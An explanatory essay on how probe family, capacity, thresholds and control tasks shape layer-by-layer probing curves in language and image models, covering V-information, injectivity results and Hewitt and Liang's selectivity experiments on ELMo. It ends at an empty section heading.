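# How the choice of probe shapes layer-by-layer probing results

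## What a layer-by-layer probing curve measures

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network's internal states contain. A researcher runs text through a trained model, records the vectors the model computes at one layer, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those vectors alone. The property might be a word's part of speech, a review's sentiment or whether a statement is true. The researcher repeats this at every layer and plots the probe's performance against the layer number to get a layer curve.

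People use such curves to say where in a model something happens. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on each layer of nine language models and concluded that models typically acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. How far we can trust such a conclusion depends on what goes into the curve, starting with the vectors.

### The vector at each layer

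A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In small models this is a list of some hundreds of numbers; in large ones it can run to tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of models like GPT-3, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's. The second part is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a result and adds it on, so a token's vector after layer 3 is a sum:

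h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are what each layer's attention and MLP parts add. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. A model's representation at a given layer is the vector, or set of vectors, it holds there for a given input.

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, whatever an early layer contributes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components cancel earlier contributions. A probe that succeeds at layer 9 may therefore depend on something that entered at layer 2, or on the embedding itself. The curve can also fall from one layer to the next.

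For a property of a single word, the probe takes that word's vector. For a property of a whole sentence, the researcher has to choose which vectors to use. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens, while *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) takes only the vector at the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

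### Training a probe

Before training a probe, researchers freeze the model by fixing all its weights, so that only the probe learns. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the model could otherwise rearrange its internal vectors to suit the probing task.

The simplest kind is the linear probe. Each class gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

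p = softmax(Wh + b)

W holds one row of weights for each class, and b holds the constants. An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers in between. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use these two forms, with the constants left out for brevity:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

p = softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h)))

The function g, called ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. (An MLP probe is the same kind of network as the MLPs inside the transformer but is otherwise unrelated to them.) This nonlinear step lets an MLP probe predict some labels that a weighted sum can't. For example, suppose a vector has two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and the label is whether the two match. No weighted sum gets more than three of the four cases right. An MLP probe with two hidden units gets all four. One unit computes g of the sum of the coordinates and the other computes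 g of minus the sum, so one of them is positive exactly when the coordinates match.

Either kind of probe learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The loss on a single example, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, and the loss over a dataset is the average. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1, the loss is 0 bits. At 0.5 it is 1 bit, and at 0.1 it is about 3.3 bits. Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. On a yes-or-no question, a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and a probe that gives it 0.99 are both counted as correct, though their losses are about 0.97 and 0.01 bits.

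Each score in a layer curve should come from held-out data, which the probe never saw in training, because a probe with enough weights can memorize its training labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, faced this problem with an image network that had 426,320 features at one probed location. They fitted each probe on 1,000 randomly chosen features, partly to keep the probes manageably small, and warned that measurements from an overfitted probe would be meaningless.

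Even a held-out score has to be compared with a baseline. With K equally common labels, guessing is right one time in K, and a probe that has learned nothing has a loss of log₂ K bits, which is one bit for a balanced yes-or-no label and about 5.5 bits for 45 equally common part-of-speech tags. If 90% of the examples carry the same label, always naming that label scores 90%, so many researchers report this majority baseline too. A stricter baseline predicts the label from the input text without using the model. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, shuffling the answers gives 6–8%, while a vector built only from the spelling of the question reaches 11–18%. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24 combinations of model and question type, and in 12 of them the probe at the layer where the signal supposedly begins did no better than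 a classifier that had only the words of the prompt.

### Probe family and capacity

A probe family is the set of functions from which training selects a probe. All linear classifiers form one family, with one function for each setting of W and b, and all MLPs with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units form another. A family's capacity is how complex a relation between representation and label it can fit, including relations that the probe has only memorised.

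For a vector of 768 numbers and 45 possible tags, a linear probe has 34,605 trainable parameters, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has 814,045. These counts are only a rough guide to what each probe can fit, because regularisation and the amount of training data also limit it.

More probe capacity has both benefits and drawbacks. A linear probe would miss a property that the model might hold in a form no weighted sum can pick out, as in the matching example above. But *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that large probes need more training data and may learn the task themselves, in which case a high score partly reflects the probe. Linear probes are also easier to train because their loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. MLP probes have no such guarantee, and in 2016 Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use multi-layer probes at all.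 Three years later, Hewitt and Liang found them at least as popular as linear ones.

### Thermometers and craftspeople

Researchers had trained classifiers on fixed word vectors before 2016. The practice of putting a linear probe on every layer of a deep network began that year with Alain and Bengio, who worked on image recognition. Hewitt and Liang credit two language-processing groups with independently introducing probes on intermediate layers in the same year. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points in the network at once without disturbing it.

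When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the linear probe's error was 0.99 at the input, slightly better than the 0.999 expected from guessing. It fell almost without interruption to 0.31 at the last block they probed. As they point out, the later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the earlier ones, because they are computed from them. On their account, the curve measures how well a linear classifier can separate the categories at each depth, which can improve even as the network loses information overall.

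In one of their smaller experiments, they trained probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits while the network's weights were still random. The probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. A curve that improves with depth is therefore not, by itself, evidence of something the model learned.

Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. A capable probe can score well even on a poor representation, and its score then tells you less about the representation. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), which depends on the probe g, the model f, the data D_O used to train the model, and the data D_P used to train and test the probe. A layer curve holds all of these fixed and varies only the layer. The points on one curve are therefore comparable in a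 limited sense, since the same probe family produced them all, but they still depend on the probe.

The craftspeople comparison seems to me the better guide of the two, if only because nobody can take the reading without choosing a probe.

### Three ways to read one curve

Suppose someone trains a linear probe for a balanced yes-or-no property on each layer of a 12-layer model. The numbers below are invented.

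| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 79 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 82 |
| Gain over previous layer | – | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The curve supports three different answers to the question of which layer has the property. The peak layer, where the curve is highest, is layer 10. The onset layer, where the curve first passes a stated threshold, is layer 3 if the threshold is 60%. The largest gain from one layer to the next comes at layer 7. These layers are spread over more than half the network, even though they come from the same model, probe and data. Each is a reasonable answer to a different question, such as where a linear probe does best or where it first passes the threshold, so a report that says only that the property "emerges at" a layer is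 ambiguous.

The onset layer depends on the threshold. On the invented curve, it is layer 6 at 70% and layer 8 at 80%, and there is no onset layer at 90%. Published thresholds vary about this much. Jin and colleagues use 70% accuracy as the threshold for effective comprehension, and accuracy on one of their reasoning datasets never reliably exceeds it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which probes for digits and carries in arithmetic, looks for accuracy at or near 100%. Rana sets the threshold relative to each curve, taking the first layer that covers half the distance from chance to the peak. On the invented curve, that threshold is 67.5%, which gives layer 6.

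Noise also makes the peak's location uncertain. If the test set has 1,000 examples, each accuracy near the top of the invented curve has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as layer 10's lead over its neighbours. Real curves are often just as flat. Diera and Scherp, who probed for relations such as synonymy in three models, found that peak accuracy exceeded the average over all layers by only 2 to 7 points, with wide confidence intervals for the peak's location. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an uncertainty range for one property's peak that covers nearly the whole network, and therefore makes no claim about depth from that peak.

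Picking the layer with the largest gain works well when the curve has a clear jump, as it does in Rana's measurements. He averaged the vectors of all questions to which the model gave the same answer, then checked whether a new question's vector was nearest the right average, so no classifier was trained. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that passed this test rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, which is both the onset layer and the layer with the largest gain. The share peaks later, at 94%. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a much flatter curve for sentiment probes on a 12-layer model, with layers numbered from 0. Accuracy is already 80.9% at layer 0, peaks at 84.7% at layer 8 and ends at 84.4%. Between layers 4 and 11, the largest single step is 0.9 points. A 60% threshold would put the onset at layer 0, and the choice of the layer with the largest gain would depend on fractions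 of a point.

Gains also depend on which layers each probe receives as input. Tenney and colleagues measured gains for BERT, an early and much-studied language model, as part of their argument that it handles parts of speech in earlier layers than coreference. Each of their probes received the current layer and all the layers below it. The resulting gain is not the same as the difference in score between two single-layer probes, though both might be labeled "gain" in a plot.

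All of these readings can change with the probe, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a second researcher trains an MLP probe on the same twelve sets of vectors. If it scored ten points higher than the first probe at every layer, the peak and the largest gain would stay at the same layers, but the onset at 60% would move from layer 3 to layer 1. If the improvement were larger in the early layers than in the late ones, all three could move.

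A plateau in probing accuracy may reflect a limit of the model or of the probe. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes linear probes on a one-billion-parameter model that level off at about 77% on two tasks that require combining several words. The model may represent those properties only that well, or 77% may be the most a linear probe can get from vectors averaged over a sentence, however good the representation is. The paper leaves both explanations open because the accuracies alone cannot distinguish between them. A rise, jump or peak in accuracy could likewise come from either the model or the probe.

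## Why a powerful probe can flatten the curve

If a probe could fit any function and had unlimited training data, its layer curve would be flat or nearly so, whatever the model does. To see why, we need a measure of how much information a representation contains about a label.

The entropy of a label, H(Y), is the lowest average loss anyone can reach while knowing only how common each label is. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the lowest average loss for someone who also has the representation R and knows the true probability of every label given R. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

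I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

The argument for a flat curve then goes as follows.

1. The model computes each layer from the layer before it and from nothing else.
2. Processing cannot add information about a label. Anyone who has the layer-3 vectors can run layer 4 on them, so every prediction that is possible from layer 4 is also possible from layer 3. In symbols, I(Y; R₄) ≤ I(Y; R₃). This is the data-processing inequality.
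3. If layer 4 discards nothing, someone who has the layer-4 vectors can work back to the layer-3 vectors, so the inequality holds in the other direction too. If no layer discards anything, the mutual information is equal at all of them.
4. An unlimited probe with unlimited data reaches a loss of exactly H(Y | R), which is then the same at every layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to BERT and concludes that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. The argument combines the data-processing inequality, which is a theorem, with assumptions about the model and the probe.

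### One token's vector is not the whole layer

The inequality compares all the vectors at one layer with all the vectors at the next. A word-level probe usually gets only one of these vectors, and because of attention, that vector depends on the previous layer's vectors at other positions as well as its own.

Pimentel and colleagues give the example of the word "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". At layer 0, the vector for "love" depends only on the word and perhaps its position, so even an ideal probe could not reliably tell subject from object. After a layer of attention, the vector can also contain information about the neighbouring words, so an ideal probe can do better. The curve for that one vector then rises, even though the layer as a whole has gained no information.

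Information about the input can also leave a single vector and return in a later layer. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimates how much each position's vector reveals about the input token at that position. This information decreases with depth in a model trained to predict the next word, but in a model trained to fill in blanked-out words, it decreases and then recovers in the top two layers. The data-processing inequality rules out such a recovery for all of a layer's vectors taken together.

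The same caution applies to sentence vectors made by averaging. The average at layer 4 cannot be computed from the average at layer 3 alone, because the model computes layer 4 from the individual vectors. An ideal probe's curve could therefore rise for averaged vectors as well.

### Do the layers lose anything?

Many individual parts of a transformer discard information. ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, and the normalisation step gives practically the same output for a vector and its double. But a language model receives sequences of tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and only finitely many sequences fit into its context window. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that the models are invertible on real token inputs, even though their components are not invertible over all possible vectors.

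A function is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, any two different prompts produce different final vectors at the last position with probability one.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The first case is impossible because some hand-chosen weights give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation has zero probability of picking weights in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights into it. Someone could still deliberately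 make two prompts share a vector, for instance by giving two words the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six trained models and found no collisions at any layer. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to the last position's vector at each layer and also found no collisions, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers. For BERT, which is not a decoder-only model, Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two vectors coincide, reasoning that sentences are countable and vectors are not.

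So the assumption that layers lose no information about the input is close to true for ordinary models at ordinary precision. A low probing score is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks such information, and Nikolaou and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

Injectivity does not make the information easy to extract. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors at layer 1 was 0.001. The vectors are distinct, but a probe trained on a few thousand examples may never detect a difference that small. Nikolaou and colleagues recover whole prompts from the vectors at one layer with an algorithm called SIPIT. It goes through the positions in order and runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts. As a probe, SIPIT is very powerful because it contains a copy of the model up to that layer.

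The theorem also covers randomly initialised models. Injectivity is therefore not a sign of learning, since even an untrained network preserves the information in its prompts.

*i-RevNet* (2018) gives direct evidence that a representation can become more useful with depth while its information stays constant. It describes an image network built so that its input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the categories still become progressively more separated with depth. Mutual information is constant across such a network, so it can't measure this improvement.

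### Information for a limited observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, bring the observer into the definition. The observer may choose only from a family V of functions, each of which turns a representation into a probability for every label. For probing, V is the probe family. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can approach:

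H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | r)

Here f(y | r) is the probability that f gives to the correct label y after receiving the representation r. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who has no representation and must give one fixed set of probabilities. The V-information is the reduction in loss that the representation makes possible:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

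The family must also allow the observer to ignore the representation, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. Enlarging V can lower the V-entropy but never raise it.

V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so it can grow from one layer to the next. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the classical result that deterministic processing adds no information as one of three paradoxes for machine learning. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games from the rules alone, yet learned almost nothing by the classical account. The paper resolves the paradox as V-information does, by limiting the observer's computation.

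### Four signs and their product

A small invented model shows how the onset layer depends on V. The inputs are four independent signs, x₁ to x₄, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label y is their product. The model has three layers:

R₀ = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

R₁ = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₁x₂, x₃x₄)

R₂ = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₁x₂x₃x₄)

Every layer contains the four signs, and the signs determine the label. Each layer therefore has one bit of mutual information with the label, so an unlimited probe has a flat curve.

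Now suppose the probe's score s can only be a polynomial of degree at most d in the coordinates of the representation, and the probe assigns the label +1 probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probe is linear when d = 1. The loss on an example with label y is log₂(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when s has the same sign as y and is far from zero.

The label is balanced, so H_V(Y) is one bit. For each degree and layer, H_V(Y | R) depends only on whether the polynomial can contain the full product x₁x₂x₃x₄.

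Suppose the probe cannot multiply all four signs together. The square of a sign is always 1, so after multiplying out, s is a constant plus a weighted sum of products of one, two or three different signs. Multiplying such a product by y leaves the product of the missing signs. For example, x₁x₂ times y is x₃x₄, and x₁ times y is x₂x₃x₄. The constant becomes a multiple of y. Each of these terms averages to zero over the sixteen possible inputs, so the average of ys is zero, whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of ys, so its average can't be lower than its value at the average of ys, which is log₂(1 + e⁰), or one bit. The probe reaches exactly one bit by setting s = 0. H_V(Y | R) is therefore one bit, and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

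If the polynomial can contain the full product, the probe can use the score s = k·x₁x₂x₃x₄. Then ys equals k for every input, and the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)). This is about 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows, so H_V(Y | R) is 0 bits and the V-information is 1 bit.

At layer 0 the probe has to multiply four coordinates to form the full product, which takes degree 4. At layer 1 it multiplies x₁x₂ by x₃x₄, which takes degree 2. At layer 2 the product is already a coordinate. The V-information, in bits, is:

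| Highest degree of the probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Onset layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. Two people using different probes can both be right if one reports that the product "emerges at layer 2" and the other finds it at layer 0.

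Accuracy can give yet another answer. At layer 0, the linear score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 1 has the correct sign for 11 of the 16 inputs, or 69%. A researcher using this classifier with a 60% accuracy threshold would place the onset at layer 0, where the linear V-information is zero. The two measures differ because the classifier's errors are large. Its score is 3 away from zero in all five wrong cases, but only 1 away in ten of the eleven correct cases. Training with cross-entropy penalises those confident errors and pushes the score to zero for every input.

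*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a network trained on a closely related task. The network receives four short vectors and decides whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. If each vector were a single sign, the answer would be the product of the four. The experiment used interventions rather than probes. Sutter and colleagues searched for a map that isolates the part of a layer representing an intermediate result, such as whether the first two vectors are equal. They then swapped that part between inputs and counted how often the output changed as it should. Success dropped substantially at the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect at every layer with nonlinear ones.

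The same kind of map also succeeded more than 80% of the time on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. So the method that gives the researcher a flat curve can no longer distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating mutual information. Any probe's expected loss on new data splits into two parts:

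expected loss = H(Y | R) + D

D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero for a perfect probe and never negative. H(Y) minus the expected loss can therefore underestimate the mutual information but never overestimate it, and a probe with a lower loss gives a better estimate. On this view, a researcher who chooses a weaker probe accepts a larger error in the estimate.

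Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reject the question because there is no difference between the two in terms of mutual information. They trained 50 deep MLP probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

They are right that a researcher has to try strong probes before claiming that a layer lacks information about a property. The linear probe in the example extracts 0 bits at layer 0, although that layer contains all four signs. Even when strong probes fail, the failure proves little if the layer is injective.

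But Pimentel and colleagues' argument also removes the reason for drawing a layer curve. If the layers lose nothing, a perfect probe of a whole layer measures how well the sentence determines its syntax, which is a fact about language. They say so, and ask whether probing makes sense as a scientific enterprise.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information was never the goal. They note that an encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the definition allows unlimited work, including breaking the code. But the decrypted version is more useful to a reader because the decrypting is already done. Similarly, a model can do useful work on a sentence by making a property easier to predict. Xu and colleagues had used encryption to make the same point about V-information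 in general, and Hewitt and colleagues adopt V-information as the quantity that probes should estimate.

The encryption example answers the objection that all layers contain the same information. It also shows that a rising curve can reflect computation done by the layers. In the four-sign model, layer 1 multiplies the signs in pairs, which raises a degree-2 probe's curve by one bit. A linear probe's curve doesn't rise until layer 2, and a degree-4 probe could do all the multiplication itself.

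The reply leaves open which family V to use. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct one. They regard the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, which the researcher has to justify on grounds outside the theory. One possible ground is what the rest of the model can use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this motive for simple probes, because a property that a simple probe can extract may also be easy for later parts of the system to use. They accept that a model may make syntax easier to extract, but object that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction (they mention Xu and colleagues as a possible exception). Counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is wide enough. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues, including Pimentel, wrote that the probing literature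 never resolved the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy.

For comparing layers, Hewitt and colleagues have the better argument. Mutual information cannot distinguish between layers that preserve all the information, whereas V-information can, provided that the researcher states V, the family of probes allowed. Any onset layer is then relative to that family.

In practice, no probe is unlimited. A polynomial of degree 4 in 768 coordinates has about 15 billion weights, far more than any labelled dataset could determine. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments on Turkish parts of speech, the best probe had a loss of 0.36 bits on BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits on fastText vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. They assume that each BERT vector is unique and so identifies its word, which means an ideal probe would do at least as well with BERT as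 with fastText. The real probe, trained on about 38,000 tokens, did worse with BERT, which shows the effect of limited data. Slopes in a large probe's curve can therefore come from differences in how much data the probe needs at each layer.

### Why real curves rise and then fall

Many linear probes do best in a model's middle layers. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain how this can happen even though information cannot grow from one layer to the next. The probe's estimate is the true mutual information minus the probe's error, which is D in the previous equation. D shrinks as the classes become easier to separate with a weighted sum, and the estimate rises as long as D shrinks faster than the information falls. In later layers the estimate can fall, either because the layers lose information or because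 the classes become harder to separate linearly again.

Choi and colleagues tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers. They cut recordings in six languages into single words, passed each word through the model and averaged its vectors over time. They then used a linear probe to classify each averaged vector as one of 76 words. The probe's estimate of the mutual information rose towards the middle layers and fell after them.

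For comparison, Choi and colleagues used the rest of the model as the probe. For layer 6, for example, they took that layer's representation as input and fine-tuned all the later layers together with a linear output. These estimates were higher than the linear ones throughout. They also trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units at five of the layers, and its estimates fell between the other two. They conclude that the later layers still contain the information about the words, but in a nonlinear form that the linear probe misses. On this reading, most of the fall in the linear curve comes from the probe.

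The fine-tuned probe's capacity varies by layer, which complicates the comparison. It includes many transformer layers when it starts near the input and hardly any when it starts near the output. Its estimates drop steeply near the top, where it is almost a linear probe. The MLP probe has a fixed size, so it gives a cleaner comparison, though at only five points. Choi and colleagues invoke the data-processing inequality for their curves, but it does not strictly apply from one time-averaged vector to the next, so some of the rise could be a real gain in what the average contains.

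Accuracy again gave a slightly different picture. In the earlier layers, fine-tuning extracted more bits than the linear probe but was slightly less accurate.

The rise and fall did not appear for every task. When Choi and colleagues probed for 99 phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, the linear estimate did not fall in the later layers. They suspected that this was due to the difficulty of the task, and tested the idea by changing which words they included. They had originally kept only words with at least 200 recordings. Using the same model and kind of probe, they raised that minimum, which left fewer words with more examples each and made the task easier. The rise and fall in the linear curve became smaller.

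## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to find out how much of a task a probe has learned on its own. In a control task, they train the same kind of probe on the same vectors, but with random labels. The model can't have learned those labels, so a probe that still does well must have memorised them. They then compare the probe's accuracy on the control task with its accuracy on the real task.

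### Random labels for words

In a control task, the researcher assigns each word type (distinct word) a random label, independently of the labels of other types. Every token of that type gets the same label, whatever sentence it appears in.

The part-of-speech version draws each word's tag from a set of 45. If "run" draws tag 12, then every "run" in the training and test sentences has tag 12, whether it is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang draw the tags with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, so the mix of labels is similar in both tasks.

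Their other task is dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". For the control version, Hewitt and Liang give each word type one of three rules, with equal probability. Depending on the rule, every token of that type attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. A fixed random position for each word type wouldn't work because some sentences would be too short. A six-word sentence, for example, has no position 17.

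To solve a control task, the probe has to recognise the word from its vector and then produce the label that belongs to that word. Knowing the label of "cat" is no help with "dog", so the probe must memorise each one separately. With a word that never occurred in training, it can only guess. This puts a ceiling on control accuracy. Suppose 95% of the test tokens have types that occurred in training, and guessing is right 10% of the time on the rest. The ceiling is then

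0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.955, or 95.5%.

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a lookup table with no trained weights reaches this ceiling. The table returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task in this example and reaches the ceiling on the control, its selectivity is 1.5 points. Unseen words alone add to selectivity, because a probe can often work out the real tag of a new word but can only guess its random one.

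### The experiment on ELMo

ELMo is a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. The recurrent layers read a sentence word by word, in both directions. Hewitt and Liang probed the first recurrent layer using the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text that linguists annotated with grammatical structure. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences and measured accuracy on the treebank's development set. By default, the MLP probes had 1,000 hidden units per layer and no regularisation. For dependencies, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which gives each candidate word j the score hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where hᵢ is the vector of the word in question and A is a matrix of trained weights.

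| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

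(The paper's prose gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to the probe with dropout.)

The one-layer MLP reaches 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech, only a tenth of a point above the linear probe, but it is more than 21 points better at memorising random tags. Its part-of-speech accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the result could come from the probe itself rather than the representation. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on parts of speech may come from its greater capacity.

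Geometry explains why the linear probe can't memorise as much. A linear yes-or-no classifier on vectors with d coordinates can fit any labelling of d + 1 points in general position, but for any larger set there is some labelling it can't fit. With about a thousand coordinates and tens of thousands of word types, it can't fit most random labellings. The probe still gets 71% of the tokens right, probably because a small number of common words make up much of any text.

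The dependency results are harder to interpret. The one-layer MLP scores 3.3 points higher than the bilinear probe on the real task and 10.6 points higher on the control, where it does slightly better than on the real task. Hewitt and Liang still think that a bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP to extract it. Selectivity also can't be compared between the two tasks, because one control has 45 possible labels for each word and the other has three possible rules.

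### Making probes memorise less

Hewitt and Liang then tried to reduce the probes' memorisation without hurting their accuracy on the real task. For part-of-speech tagging, cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2, while control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. The equivalent limit for a linear probe, which reduces the vector to 10 numbers before assigning a tag, raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered real accuracy by 0.2 points. Probes with hundreds of hidden units are therefore much larger than this task requires.

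Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity, especially on dependencies. The one-layer MLP's selectivity on that task rose from −0.7 to 6.2, though its accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3 to 90.5. Training on only 4,000 or 400 sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorise random ones. On dependencies, the smaller training sets lowered accuracy too much.

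Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it didn't reliably make MLPs more selective. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. But the same rate raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy on the real task from 89.0 to 90.4. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on parts of speech but made the dependency MLPs more selective.

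Even the methods that worked made MLP probes selective only at certain settings, so a researcher who wants a selective MLP has to search for those settings. Hewitt and Liang searched on a single layer of ELMo, and the best setting for one layer may not be the best for another. This matters for a layer curve because every layer needs the same probe family. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) keeps the part-of-speech control and an MLP with the default settings, but measures description length in bits instead of accuracy.

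### What is wrong with memorising?

A less selective probe may also make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on parts of speech and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling whether a word before a noun was an adjective or another noun. But they often tagged a singular name ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that an MLP can combine separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name into a tag that isn't in the representation.

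Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that more complex probes are less likely to mislead anyone about what the model has learned because they make fewer errors overall. On parts of speech, though, the difference in accuracy is 0.1 points, which is very little evidence for that conclusion. They also object to the control task itself because it removes all ambiguity. "Love", for example, must have the same tag everywhere, so the result doesn't much resemble natural language. They also question penalising memorisation, since learning words is a large part of learning a language.

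That last objection would be a good one if the aim were to build the best tagger, but to locate a property in a model, we need to know whether the model or the probe memorised it. If the probe has learned from its own training data that "table" is usually a noun, its success shows only that the vector identifies the word "table", which is true of the vectors at almost any layer.

### Overfitting and untrained models

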